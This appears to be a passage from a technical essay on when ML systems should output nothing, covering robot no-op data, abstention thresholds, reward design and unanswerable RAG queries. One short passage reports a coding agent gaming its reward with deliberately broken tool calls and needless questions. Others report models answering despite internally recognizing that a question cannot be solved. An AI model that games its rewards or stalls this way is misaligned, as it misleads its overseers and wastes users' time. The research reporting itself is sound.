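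Developers in robot learning have had the opposite problem. *Behavior cloning* trains a model, called a *policy*, to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations. Most recordings include steps in which nothing happens, for example because the operator hesitates. Each of these steps, called *no-ops*, becomes an example in which doing nothing is the correct action.

A no-op is riskier for a robot than an empty transcript is for a speech recognizer, because the robot's next input depends on its last action. Suppose a policy with no memory is trained on an operator who always pauses for nine steps before reaching for a cup. The camera image is the same at all ten steps, so the policy can't distinguish the tenth from the first nine, and it learns to give a no-op 90% probability whenever it sees that image. If it always picks the most likely action, it does nothing, gets the same image again, and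 never moves.

*OpenVLA* (2024) reports this kind of failure. OpenVLA is a *vision-language-action* model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Every demonstration in one of its datasets, BridgeData V2, began with an all-zero action, and policies trained on the original data often predicted zeros and froze. Deleting the first step of each demonstration prevented this in most cases. For LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, the team deleted every step in which the arm hardly moved and the gripper didn't change.

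The team couldn't retrain RT-2-X, an older model with the same problem. They used its second most likely action at every step, since the most likely one was often to do nothing. This got the robot moving, but it also overrode the model's first choice when that choice was a useful movement.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a related failure, the *inertia problem*, in self-driving policies trained on simulated driving. A car stopped at a red light stays still in nearly all of the recorded steps, so the policy learns to link low speed with not accelerating. When the light turns green, the car's speed is still zero, so it may never move off.

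The share of trips that failed because the car stayed still rose as the training data increased from 2 to 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. Adding more hours of the same kind of driving does not change the proportion of stationary steps or make the moment of setting off less rare. That moment is the counterpart example, because the car's speed is still zero but the correct action is to accelerate.

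Codevilla and colleagues kept the stationary steps and trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the camera image, so that it would pick up visual signs such as traffic lights. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the share of successful trips from 66% to 90% on empty roads, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still got stuck. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) added a separate loss for deciding whether to stop or go, but a few failures remained. It notes that stuck cars in regular or dense traffic could start moving again because other vehicles moved, which fits the explanation that an unchanging input keeps a policy stuck.

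### Deleting every pause removes the ability to wait

Many teams still delete idle steps. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026), for example, removes frames in which a robot arm moves by no more than a millimeter, hardly turns and keeps its fingers still. This keeps the robot from freezing, but it can also remove every example in which the robot should hold still.

*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a robot receives no instruction. Each of six models ran 200 trials in a simulated kitchen, and the robot started moving in all 1,200. Five of the models completed a task nobody had requested, such as putting a bowl on a plate, in 30.5% to 94.0% of their trials.

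The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models, GR00T N1.7, with a null share of about 15%. They used demonstrations without idle steps, but replaced some instructions with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and set the correct action in those cases to holding still. They repeated the training with three random seeds and compared the resulting models with one trained on the same demonstrations without the replacements.

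| | No null examples | With null examples |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the requested task | 92.5% | 91.5% to 95.0% |
| Completed a task with no real instruction | 60.5% to 63.0% | 0% |
| Held still with no real instruction | 0% | 1.0% to 100%, depending on the seed and input |
| Completed a task when the instruction named an absent object | 63.5% | 66% to 70% |

The null examples stopped the unrequested tasks without making the robot worse at real ones, but they did not reliably keep the arm still. With one seed, the arm stayed within 5 centimeters of its starting point in at least 87.5% of trials for every type of input. With the other two, tiny movements often added up to more than 5 centimeters over 300 steps. An exact "do nothing" action would avoid this drift, because the model would not have to output zero for every movement.

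The last row is the most informative about which examples to choose. When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, the robot always started moving and usually completed some other task. The null and ordinary training examples had the same kinds of camera images and differed only in whether the text looked like an instruction. A model could fit those examples perfectly without comparing the instruction with the scene, and this one apparently did. To teach that comparison, developers would need pairs of examples that share an instruction, such as "pick up the mug", but show a mug in only one of the two images.

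*CrafterDojo* (2025) describes a less drastic way to delete pauses. In recordings of Crafter, a survival game, half of all actions were no-ops. The researchers removed no-ops during sleep and all other runs of no-ops shorter than 20 steps, which left about 3%. The remaining pauses included useful ones, such as waiting beside a stone to block a skeleton's arrows. The game score was 97.68 with this filtering and 95.48 without it. The researchers did not test deleting every no-op, so the benefit of keeping the long pauses is unproven.

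### Rules for choosing examples

- **Pair null examples with counterparts.** The two should differ in whatever makes nothing the correct output, and as little as possible in anything else. For speech, that means recording the invented phrases in the same noisy rooms that supply the silent clips.

- **Include whatever the model must keep doing.** Developers of a multilingual recognizer need speech from all its languages in the fine-tuning data. If they have only null examples, they should change few weights and stop early.

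- **Tune the null share for each task.** They should count how often the model sees null examples during training, because sampling can make this very different from their share of the dataset.

- **Delete accidental pauses and keep deliberate ones.** If the data has no deliberate pauses, developers should add examples of when to wait.

- **Choose between models by their errors on new inputs.** This requires separate rates for false outputs and false silences, including on counterparts that were not in the training data. Several random seeds are worth the cost, since one of Jang and colleagues' three looked close to a solution and the other two did not.

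## When should a system choose nothing?

Even a well-trained model is rarely certain that an input calls for nothing. If a speech recognizer estimates a 30% chance that a clip contains speech, it could output its best transcript or a blank one. The better choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

Let *q* be the probability that the input calls for an output, *f* the cost of a false output and *m* the cost of a false silence. Producing something is a mistake with probability 1 − *q*, so its average cost is (1 − *q*)*f*. Returning nothing has an average cost of *qm*. Producing something is cheaper when (1 − *q*)*f* < *qm*, which rearranges to

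*q* > *f*/(*f* + *m*)

If missing a sentence and inventing one are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the recognizer should leave the clip blank. If missing a sentence is four times as bad, the threshold is 20% and the recognizer should write the transcript. Developers only need to decide how bad one error is relative to the other, not how bad each is in absolute terms. The rule also works for a search engine's relevance scores, once they are converted into probabilities.

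Whisper's default no-speech threshold of 0.6 means a clip needs at least a 40% chance of speech to get a transcript. If the probabilities were accurate and there were no second test, the threshold would suit a developer who considers a false silence 1.5 times as bad as a false output.

The rule assumes that any output will have the right content. If wrong content carries a penalty of *w* and the content would be right with probability *r*, the threshold becomes *f*/(*f* + *m* − (1 − *r*)*w*). With *f* = *m* = 1, *w* = 2 and *r* = 0.75, it rises from 50% to 67%. An unreliable system should therefore produce output less often. But some of the resulting empty responses are abstentions, because the system withholds an output despite evidence that the user needs one.

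### Chow's reject option

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a pattern recognizer that can decline doubtful cases. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to Chow's work in 1957. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of *d*, choosing the most likely label has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of that label. The recognizer should therefore decline whenever *p* is below 1 − *d*. For example, if *d* is 0.2, it should decline when *p* is below 80%.

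In Chow's problem every object has a correct label, so declining always costs something. A null output costs nothing when it is right. Many systems need both options, and the same arithmetic shows when to use each. Let a false output cost 1, a false silence 4, and passing the clip to a person 0.5:

| Chance of speech | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 12.5% | Return an empty transcript |
| 12.5% to 50% | Pass the clip to a person |
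| Above 50% | Write the transcript |

The clip with a 30% chance of speech would go to a person. Without that option, the recognizer would transcribe it, because the threshold for transcribing would be 20%.

A system may also decline an input because the input resembles nothing in the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this novelty rejection and distinguishes it from ambiguity rejection, where several labels are plausible. A recognizer trained only on speech might reject a silent clip as novel. That would prevent a false output, but it would only show that the clip is unfamiliar. The recognizer could reject a recording in a rare language for the same reason.

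### Cursor's reward for showing nothing

Rewards can set the same kind of threshold. The code editor Cursor's Tab feature predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company trained the model in 2025 to show fewer unwanted suggestions.

One established method adds a second model as a filter. According to the post, the programmer Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15% on such a filter. The filter used 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to decide when to show a suggestion, so it trained the model with reinforcement learning on real users' reactions. In the post's simplified version, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for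 a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing.

If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward of showing a suggestion is positive when *p* is above 25%, so the best policy is to show suggestions above that level and hide the rest. Here *f* is 0.25 and *m* is 0.75. Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 would move the threshold to 50%. The model never has to output *p*, although it presumably learns something like it. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code, so the released model's threshold may not be exactly 25%.

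The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected many fewer. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, 1,000 suggestions with 700 rejections would become 790 suggestions with 487 rejections.

A withheld suggestion scores 0 whether the programmer needed no edit or the model could not guess which edit was needed. Jackson and colleagues mostly mean the second case, which is abstention. The programmer sees no suggestion in either case, so the difference matters much less here than it does for a network alert.

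Withholding a suggestion also prevents anyone from finding out whether the user would have accepted it. A model that becomes too cautious gets little feedback that could correct it, unless it sometimes shows suggestions at random.

A reward of 0 can also encourage the wrong behavior. According to a summary on daily.dev, Cursor later found that its coding agent, Composer, learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken tool calls and to delay edits by asking unnecessary questions. Graders should score broken tool calls and unnecessary questions separately from a deliberate choice to output nothing.

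### Correcting for the base rate

A threshold only works if the probabilities are right for the place where people use the system. Zolkepli's best recognizer had a null share of 47%, but in a dictation app perhaps 5% of clips are silent. A model trained with too many null examples will overestimate the chance that nothing is correct. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, treat this problem for classifiers in general. The correction rescales the odds:

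odds of nothing in use = model's odds of nothing × [*b*/(1 − *b*)] ÷ [*s*/(1 − *s*)]

Here *s* is the null share in training and *b* is the base rate of empty cases in use. With *s* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.05, the correction divides the odds by 19. If the model gives a clip a 90% chance of being silent, its odds are 9 to 1. The corrected odds are 9/19, or 0.47, which is a probability of 32%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the recognizer should transcribe this clip and return nothing only when the uncorrected probability exceeds 95%.

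A developer who leaves the model's threshold at 50% is in effect treating a false output as 19 times as costly as a false silence. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves a related result on how to build unequal costs into a classifier by changing the share of negative examples. It also argues that this has little effect with some standard learning methods, so adjusting the threshold afterwards is more dependable, and it requires no retraining.

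In a model that writes text, the same correction lowers the end token's score at the first step by log 19, or about 2.94. The formula assumes that the model's probabilities match its training data and that only the proportions have changed. If the silent clips in use come from a different kind of microphone than the training clips, the developer will need to check the probabilities on labeled clips from that microphone.

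### Reasoning models that abstain less

Accurate probabilities are no use if the model does not act on them. Research on abstention suggests that models often fail to do so, and that some kinds of training make this worse.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than comparable models without that training. The researchers made some math and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts, and gave definite answers even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. Letting models reason for longer generally made abstention even worse.

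Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested both a cause and a remedy. They trained four models on competition math with a reward for correct answers, which cut refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80% in some cases. They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a key fact. On those problems, only "I don't know" earned the reward. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

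| | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Refused unanswerable math word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Refused unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Solved grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 90% | 85% |
| Solved harder problems (MATH-500) | 72% | 72% |
| Solved competition problems (AMC 2023) | 57% | 50% |

The refusals carried over from math to factual questions. But all the answerable test sets were math, so the 99% could partly reflect a new habit of refusing any factual question. Testing on answerable factual questions would show whether it does.

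The lost accuracy may come partly from the reward itself. Suppose a problem is answerable with probability *q* and, if it is, the model would solve it with probability *r*. Answering earns *qr* on average and refusing earns 1 − *q*, so answering is better only when *q* is above 1/(1 + *r*). If the model would solve an answerable problem a quarter of the time, *q* must be above 80%. The reward therefore encourages refusing hard problems, even though refusing an answerable problem earns nothing.

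This method transfers well to null outputs because a problem that lacks a key fact lacks it for every model, just as a silent clip is silent for every recognizer. Developers could replace "I don't know" with an empty patch or transcript and keep the same reward. But the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, went only from 0% to 4% on the word problems. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model sometimes produces, so a model that never returns nothing may first need supervised training on examples with null outputs.

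Later studies suggest that models that fail to abstain often have a sound estimate of whether they can answer correctly but don't act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally recognize unsolvable problems but answer them anyway. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), the models' stated confidence stayed stable and useful as the penalty for errors rose, yet they failed to abstain when they should have.

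*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o used its confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain. It was equally likely to do either at a confidence of 77%, which is the right threshold if a wrong answer loses about 3.3 points and a correct one earns 1. A model can therefore have a consistent threshold that doesn't match the harm of a wrong answer and the benefit of a correct one in a particular use.

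### Stating a confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the threshold in the instructions for each test question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50% and 9 for a target of 90%. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

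Confidence targets can apply to null outputs if the grader treats "nothing" as an answer. With a target of 90%, a recognizer with 95% confidence that a clip is silent should return an empty transcript, which earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average. At 70% confidence, an empty transcript would average −2 points, so the recognizer should report that it is uncertain. A grader that gives every blank 0 points would give the recognizer no reason to distinguish these two cases.

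Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer may not be enough to make it abstain when it should. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, with error rates above 10%. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains gets 0. The models tested include Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, which newer models have since replaced.

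### Three-way rewards

Mohamadi and colleagues then made the penalty part of training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*λ* for a wrong answer, so the threshold is *λ*/(1 + *λ*). They trained separate versions of Qwen3.5-4B on math problems, each with a different penalty. The last two columns show what the average scores would be for these results under two penalties.

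| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Training with a penalty of 1 lowered correct answers by one point and wrong answers by five, which is worthwhile in most settings. A penalty of 10 lowered wrong answers by another 3.5 points but also lowered correct answers by about 25 points, which is worthwhile only where errors are very harmful.

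A high penalty can also make a model stop answering. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on everything. Abstaining always earned 0, so answering was worthwhile only if the model was 95% sure. Once every sampled response is "I don't know", training can't reward one response over another, and the model may not recover. A model trained with a penalty of 10 came close to this, abstaining on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300.

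In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the same three-way reward, with a penalty of 1, to a two-way reward that gives −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with search results supplied. With the two-way reward, the model answered 60.3% of questions correctly and 39.5% wrongly. The three-way reward halved wrong answers to 19.4% and lowered correct answers by 3.7 points to 56.6%.

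A model learns about its own reliability from these rewards, but they need to change for null outputs because they give every abstention 0. On a null example, the empty output is correct and should earn 1. Wei and colleagues also describe a variant that gives 1 for abstaining on questions where none of 256 sampled answers was correct. This is similar to a reward for null outputs, except that those questions have answers, which a better model might know. Their labels would therefore have to change with the model, unlike the label on a silent clip.

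### How training can erase the size of a penalty

A single model that follows whatever threshold the user states would be more convenient. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 for the separately trained models.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace a similar failure in another method to GRPO, a common training algorithm. For each question, GRPO samples several responses, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose six of eight responses abstain, earning 0, and two are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the average is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each wrong answer gets (−1 + 0.25)/0.43, or about −1.73. With a penalty of 9, the average and standard deviation are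 both nine times as large, so each wrong answer still gets −1.73. The size of the penalty has no effect on these normalized rewards whenever a group contains only two different rewards.

This may not explain Mohamadi and colleagues' weak result, because they used a version of GRPO without the division, at least for their logic puzzles.

He and colleagues removed the division. To stop the largest penalties from dominating training, they also gradually rescaled the rewards to 1 − *p* for a correct answer and −*p* for a wrong one, where *p* is the target. With a target of 25%, these are Cursor's 0.75 and −0.25. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the abstention rate of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, its accuracy averaged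 38 points below the target.

The arithmetic matters even more for null outputs, because every response to a null example is either a correct silence or a false output, so a simple reward has only two values. A developer who raises the penalty for false outputs from 1 to 9 would get the same update from those examples. None of these studies tested this on null outputs, but it follows from the formula. The developer would have to remove the division or set the threshold after training.

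### Stopping partway through an answer

A model that reasons at length can also stop before it finishes. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate, from a language model's internal activations at each token, the chance that the final answer will be correct. They labeled every position in a finished solution by whether that solution ended correctly. Generation stops when the estimate falls below the value of abstaining. For instance, if passing a problem to a person is worth 0.3 of a correct answer, the model stops when the estimate falls below 30%.

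With accurate estimates, this rule provably never does worse than always finishing or than deciding once at the start. It can do worse than a single later check if a solution looks bad for a while and then recovers.

The small model Phi-3 solved only 16% of Olympiad math problems correctly. When the rule made it abstain on 90% of the problems, it was right on 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for the best alternative method. On 1,000 problems, it would go from 160 correct and 840 wrong answers to 64 correct and 36 wrong. The rule would therefore remove 804 wrong answers but also 96 correct ones, which suits a system with a good fallback, such as a stronger model.

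This method concerns only uncertainty. An agent on its way to a correct finding of "no fault" has a high chance of being right, so the rule should let it finish. To use the same technique for null outputs, developers would have to train the small network on labels that instead mark whether each input called for an output. The network would then estimate *q*, which they could compare with *f*/(*f* + *m*).

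## How can a search or question-answering system return nothing?

A search engine can weigh the risk of returning a wrong result against the risk of wrongly returning nothing only if it can estimate the chance that a document answers the query. Ranking only puts documents in order, so the engine returns the first *k* however poor they are. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, contrast this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it lacks a page. Semantic search, which matches text by meaning, returns its top *k* passages even if the answer is nowhere in its index. Keyword search can return an empty list, but usually only when no document contains any of the query's words.

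### Scores that only compare documents

Developers often train a ranking model on queries that each have one relevant document and several irrelevant ones. The model gives every document a score *s*, and a common loss is

loss = −log [exp(*s*⁺) / (exp(*s*⁺) + sum of exp(*s*⁻))]

where *s*⁺ is the relevant document's score and *s*⁻ stands for the others. With a score of 2 for the relevant document and 0 for a single irrelevant one, the loss is about 0.13. With scores of 102 and 100 it is exactly the same, because the extra 100 cancels out. Training therefore teaches the model how far apart the scores should be, but not how high a good document should score.

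Many semantic search systems use a similarity score that cannot exceed 1. This limits the drift, but scores for different queries still may not be comparable, as in this invented case:

| Query | Highest-ranked document | Similarity | Contains the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the AC button on a calculator stand for? | An article about calculators | 0.82 | No |
| Who fixed the printer on the third floor? | A short chat message that names Dana | 0.58 | Yes |

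No single cutoff gets both queries right. A cutoff of 0.7 returns the useless article and hides the useful message, 0.5 returns both, and 0.9 returns neither.

Fixed-length lists also contain a lot of irrelevant text when an answer exists. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) tests company search on about 500,000 generated emails, chat messages and other documents. Keyword and vector search each returned ten documents per question, of which an average of 9.0 and 9.3, respectively, were irrelevant. An agent that searched with shell commands and chose how many documents to return averaged only 2.0 irrelevant ones, but it found fewer of the needed documents (55.8%, compared with 68.4% for keyword search).

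### Questions that only look answerable

Early question-answering systems had a similar problem. They answered by selecting a *span*, a run of words, from a passage. A system trained only on questions whose passages contained the answer would always select a span, even when the passage had no answer.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added over 50,000 unanswerable questions to an existing dataset. Crowdworkers wrote these questions to look like answerable ones. A strong system scored 86% on the old dataset and 66% on the new one, measured by word overlap with the correct answers.

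The resemblance matters because a model can reject an unrelated question just by comparing words. Chen and colleagues tested a rule that picks whichever of two questions shares more words with the passage. It chose the answerable question over an unrelated one 99.3% of the time. When the alternative was an unanswerable question written for SQuAD 2.0, it chose correctly 57.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who trains only on unrelated passages may therefore end up with a model that has learned to count shared words.

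The classic way to let such a system return nothing is the *null span*, which Google used with its BERT model in 2018. The model gives each position in the passage one score for starting the answer and one for ending it. An extra position, numbered 0 here, stands for "no answer":

best = highest value of start(*i*) + end(*j*), with *i* no later than *j*

null = start(0) + end(0)

The system answers only if its best answer's score exceeds the score for returning nothing by more than a margin *τ*. Developers choose *τ* by testing different values on questions that were not in the training data.

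Chen and colleagues use the question of when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. Suppose the passages name the director, Bong Joon-ho, and mention that the film won an award in 2019, but don't give his birth year. The scores here are invented. If "2019" gets 3.1 as a start and 2.8 as an end, the best span scores 5.9. If the null position gets 2.6 and 2.4, it scores 5.0. The difference is 0.9, so with a margin of *τ* = 0 the system answers "2019", and with *τ* = 1.5 it returns nothing. A passage that contains the real birth year, 1969, might produce a difference of 5, which exceeds both margins. But a correct answer in awkward wording might produce a difference of only 1.2, and with *τ* = 1.5 the system would wrongly return nothing.

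The comparison also uses only the single best span, so when "2019" and "in 2019" split the probability, each can score lower than "no answer" even if their combined probability is higher. Similarly, an end token can score higher than each of several competing first words.

Chen and colleagues trained a newer version of this method and tested it on sets of invented news articles, some with a necessary fact removed. It scored a complete set higher than an incomplete one only 50.8% of the time. The incomplete sets still contained plausible names and dates, so they nearly always included a span that looked like an answer.

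### Why an answer may be missing

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search system finds passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The passages may lack the answer for different reasons, and an empty result is not always correct.

A search system can return nothing because the collection doesn't contain the answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) asked models how much protection copper horse armor gives in the game Minecraft. The models could search only wiki pages from before anyone had documented that item, so the correct result set was empty.

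The search may also miss a document that exists. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* describes a user who asks for the specifications of the server in Project X. The project's documents contain only the server's ID, so the system has to search another database for that ID. A system that stopped after the first search and reported that no specifications exist would be wrong.

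In both cases the search may still return text on the right subject. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) uses the question of which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A page that explains what a 404 error means is highly relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory, which in the example is CERN.

A language model given only these passages can't determine whether the answer is elsewhere in the collection. In the Minecraft test, search put the needed passage in its top five for 91.0% of answerable questions. At that rate, if 100 of 1,000 questions have no answer in the collection, search will miss the needed passage for 81 of the other 900. The passages will then lack the answer for 181 questions, but only 100 of those (55%) have no answer in the collection. The model can safely report that *these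 passages* don't contain the answer, but a claim about the whole collection also depends on how good the search is.

*Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) examined why 800 questions from two datasets were unanswerable. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) reports that failed retrieval accounted for 50% to 74% of those from one of the datasets, TyDi QA. Many supposedly unanswerable questions therefore had an answer that the dataset's builders had not supplied.

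Developers sometimes make the reverse mistake and assume that a set of passages is insufficient if it lacks the document that the dataset labels as correct. Kochergin and Konovalov tested this assumption on 858 questions with four search systems. One question was why glucose meters don't detect other sugars. The search returned a document explaining that the meter's enzyme is specific to glucose, but the dataset had marked that document as irrelevant. Among passage sets without a document labeled correct, a language model judged that 28% contained the answer with the weakest search system and 72% with the strongest, because better search finds more good documents that nobody has labeled as correct. A test based on this assumption would penalize a model for answering these questions correctly.

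### What models do with insufficient text

In NoMIRACL, a multilingual test by Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, some models reported answers in irrelevant passages and others missed answers in relevant ones. But "irrelevant" is an imprecise term for a passage that names the right subject and lacks only the fact needed to answer the question.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the property more precisely, calling a context sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in it. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can use it while answering real users. Text containing a wrong answer can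 also be sufficient under this definition.

The researchers labeled 115 difficult cases by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched their labels 93% of the time. They then tested how five models answered the same cases:

| Model | Sufficient text: abstained | Insufficient text: abstained | Insufficient text: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
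| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.8% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.2% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

The models rarely withheld an answer that was in the text, but they often made one up when the text didn't contain it. Only 52 cases had insufficient text, so small differences between models mean little, and all five models date from 2024.

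Joren and colleagues also report that retrieval makes models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions when given no documents and on 52% when given them. Much of that drop is presumably desirable, because the documents often supplied the answer. Rashtchian and Juan report a more worrying result for Gemma, whose rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no documents to 66.1% with insufficient ones. But the second figure covers only the questions for which search had failed, and those may be harder.

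### Tests where the answer is absent

*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) presents UAEval4RAG, a framework that generates unanswerable requests for any collection of documents. The researchers made 600 requests for each of four collections, in six categories. Five categories, including nonsensical and unsafe requests, mostly concern abstention. The sixth consists of questions about recent news that the collection doesn't cover. Three models from 2023 and 2024 responded acceptably to between 77% and 97% of these news questions, and the researchers class the category as easy. A single score for all six categories would hide the differences between them. On one collection, GPT-4o responded acceptably to 81% of the news questions but only 17% of the underspecified requests.

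Sun and colleagues included 20 "Info Not Found" questions among their 500. All three of their systems got all 20 right, though GPT-5.4 both wrote and graded the answers. This is encouraging, but a system that fails 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 20 questions. A system that reports "not found" whenever its search fails will also do well on these questions, even if it misses answers to other questions. Vector search found only 46.0% of the needed documents in this test, and the published scores don't show how many of the resulting errors were false "not found" reports.

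The Minecraft test has many more unanswerable questions, 300 out of 1,000. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro built the search collection from the game's wiki as it stood on March 31, 2025, and based the unanswerable questions on pages created later. They tested 27 models, some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 40 versions. To get an unanswerable question right, a model had to acknowledge that it lacked the information.

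| | No search | One search | Up to two further searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acknowledged the missing information** | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| **Accuracy on answerable questions** | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One search improved both scores. This doesn't contradict the finding that retrieval reduces abstention, because the first row covers only questions where abstaining is correct. Further searches added almost no accuracy and made models more likely to answer when they shouldn't. For a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained after one search, but after more searching it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that instead.

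Retrieving ten passages instead of five also reduced correct abstention. A test with only answerable questions would not show this. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 1,500 answerable questions and found that adding documents seldom made an answer worse.

Many failures in the Minecraft test were denials that a new item existed, rather than invented facts about it. Qwen3 32B concluded that copper horse armor was not a real item and would therefore provide 0 armor points, when the correct number is 4. The model treated the item's absence from the pages as evidence that it wasn't in the game, but an old copy of a wiki can't support that conclusion. Someone who has just seen the item in the game would notice the error, but a program that needs a number might use the zero.

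### Making relevance scores absolute

Developers can add a *reranker*, a second model that reads each retrieved passage with the query and gives it a new score. For the system to be able to return nothing, that score should estimate the probability that the passage contains the answer.

Converting existing scores into probabilities may not be enough, because the usual conversions keep the scores in the same order. The calculator article at 0.82 would still rank above the chat message at 0.58. The reranker has to learn from passages labeled "yes" or "no", with a loss of −log *p* for "yes" and −log(1 − *p*) for "no". Adding a constant to every score then changes the loss. The training data also needs queries for which every passage is labeled "no".

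Even a good reranker becomes more likely to accept a useless passage as it checks more of them. If it accepts each useless passage with a probability of 2%, independently of the others, it will return something for 18% of unanswerable queries when it checks ten passages per query, and for 87% when it checks 100. The cutoff for accepting a passage therefore has to account for the number of passages checked.

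Ordinary rerankers have had mixed results. In one setup Peng and colleagues tested, adding GPT-4o as a reranker raised acceptable responses to unanswerable requests from 49.0% to 54.3%, but lowered correct answers from 88.4% to 77.6%. In the Minecraft test, adding a reranker and rewriting the queries made all 12 models worse at acknowledging missing information. A likely reason is that both steps find text closer to the question, which looks more convincing even when it doesn't contain the answer. Neither experiment tested a reranker trained to give accurate probabilities, so the argument for using one relies mainly on the arithmetic.

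### Checking whether the text is sufficient

A separate model can check the passages together before the language model answers. Chen and colleagues built a small one, RINSE, because instructions alone had worked poorly. When they told 12 language models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, the models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient text and refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient text.

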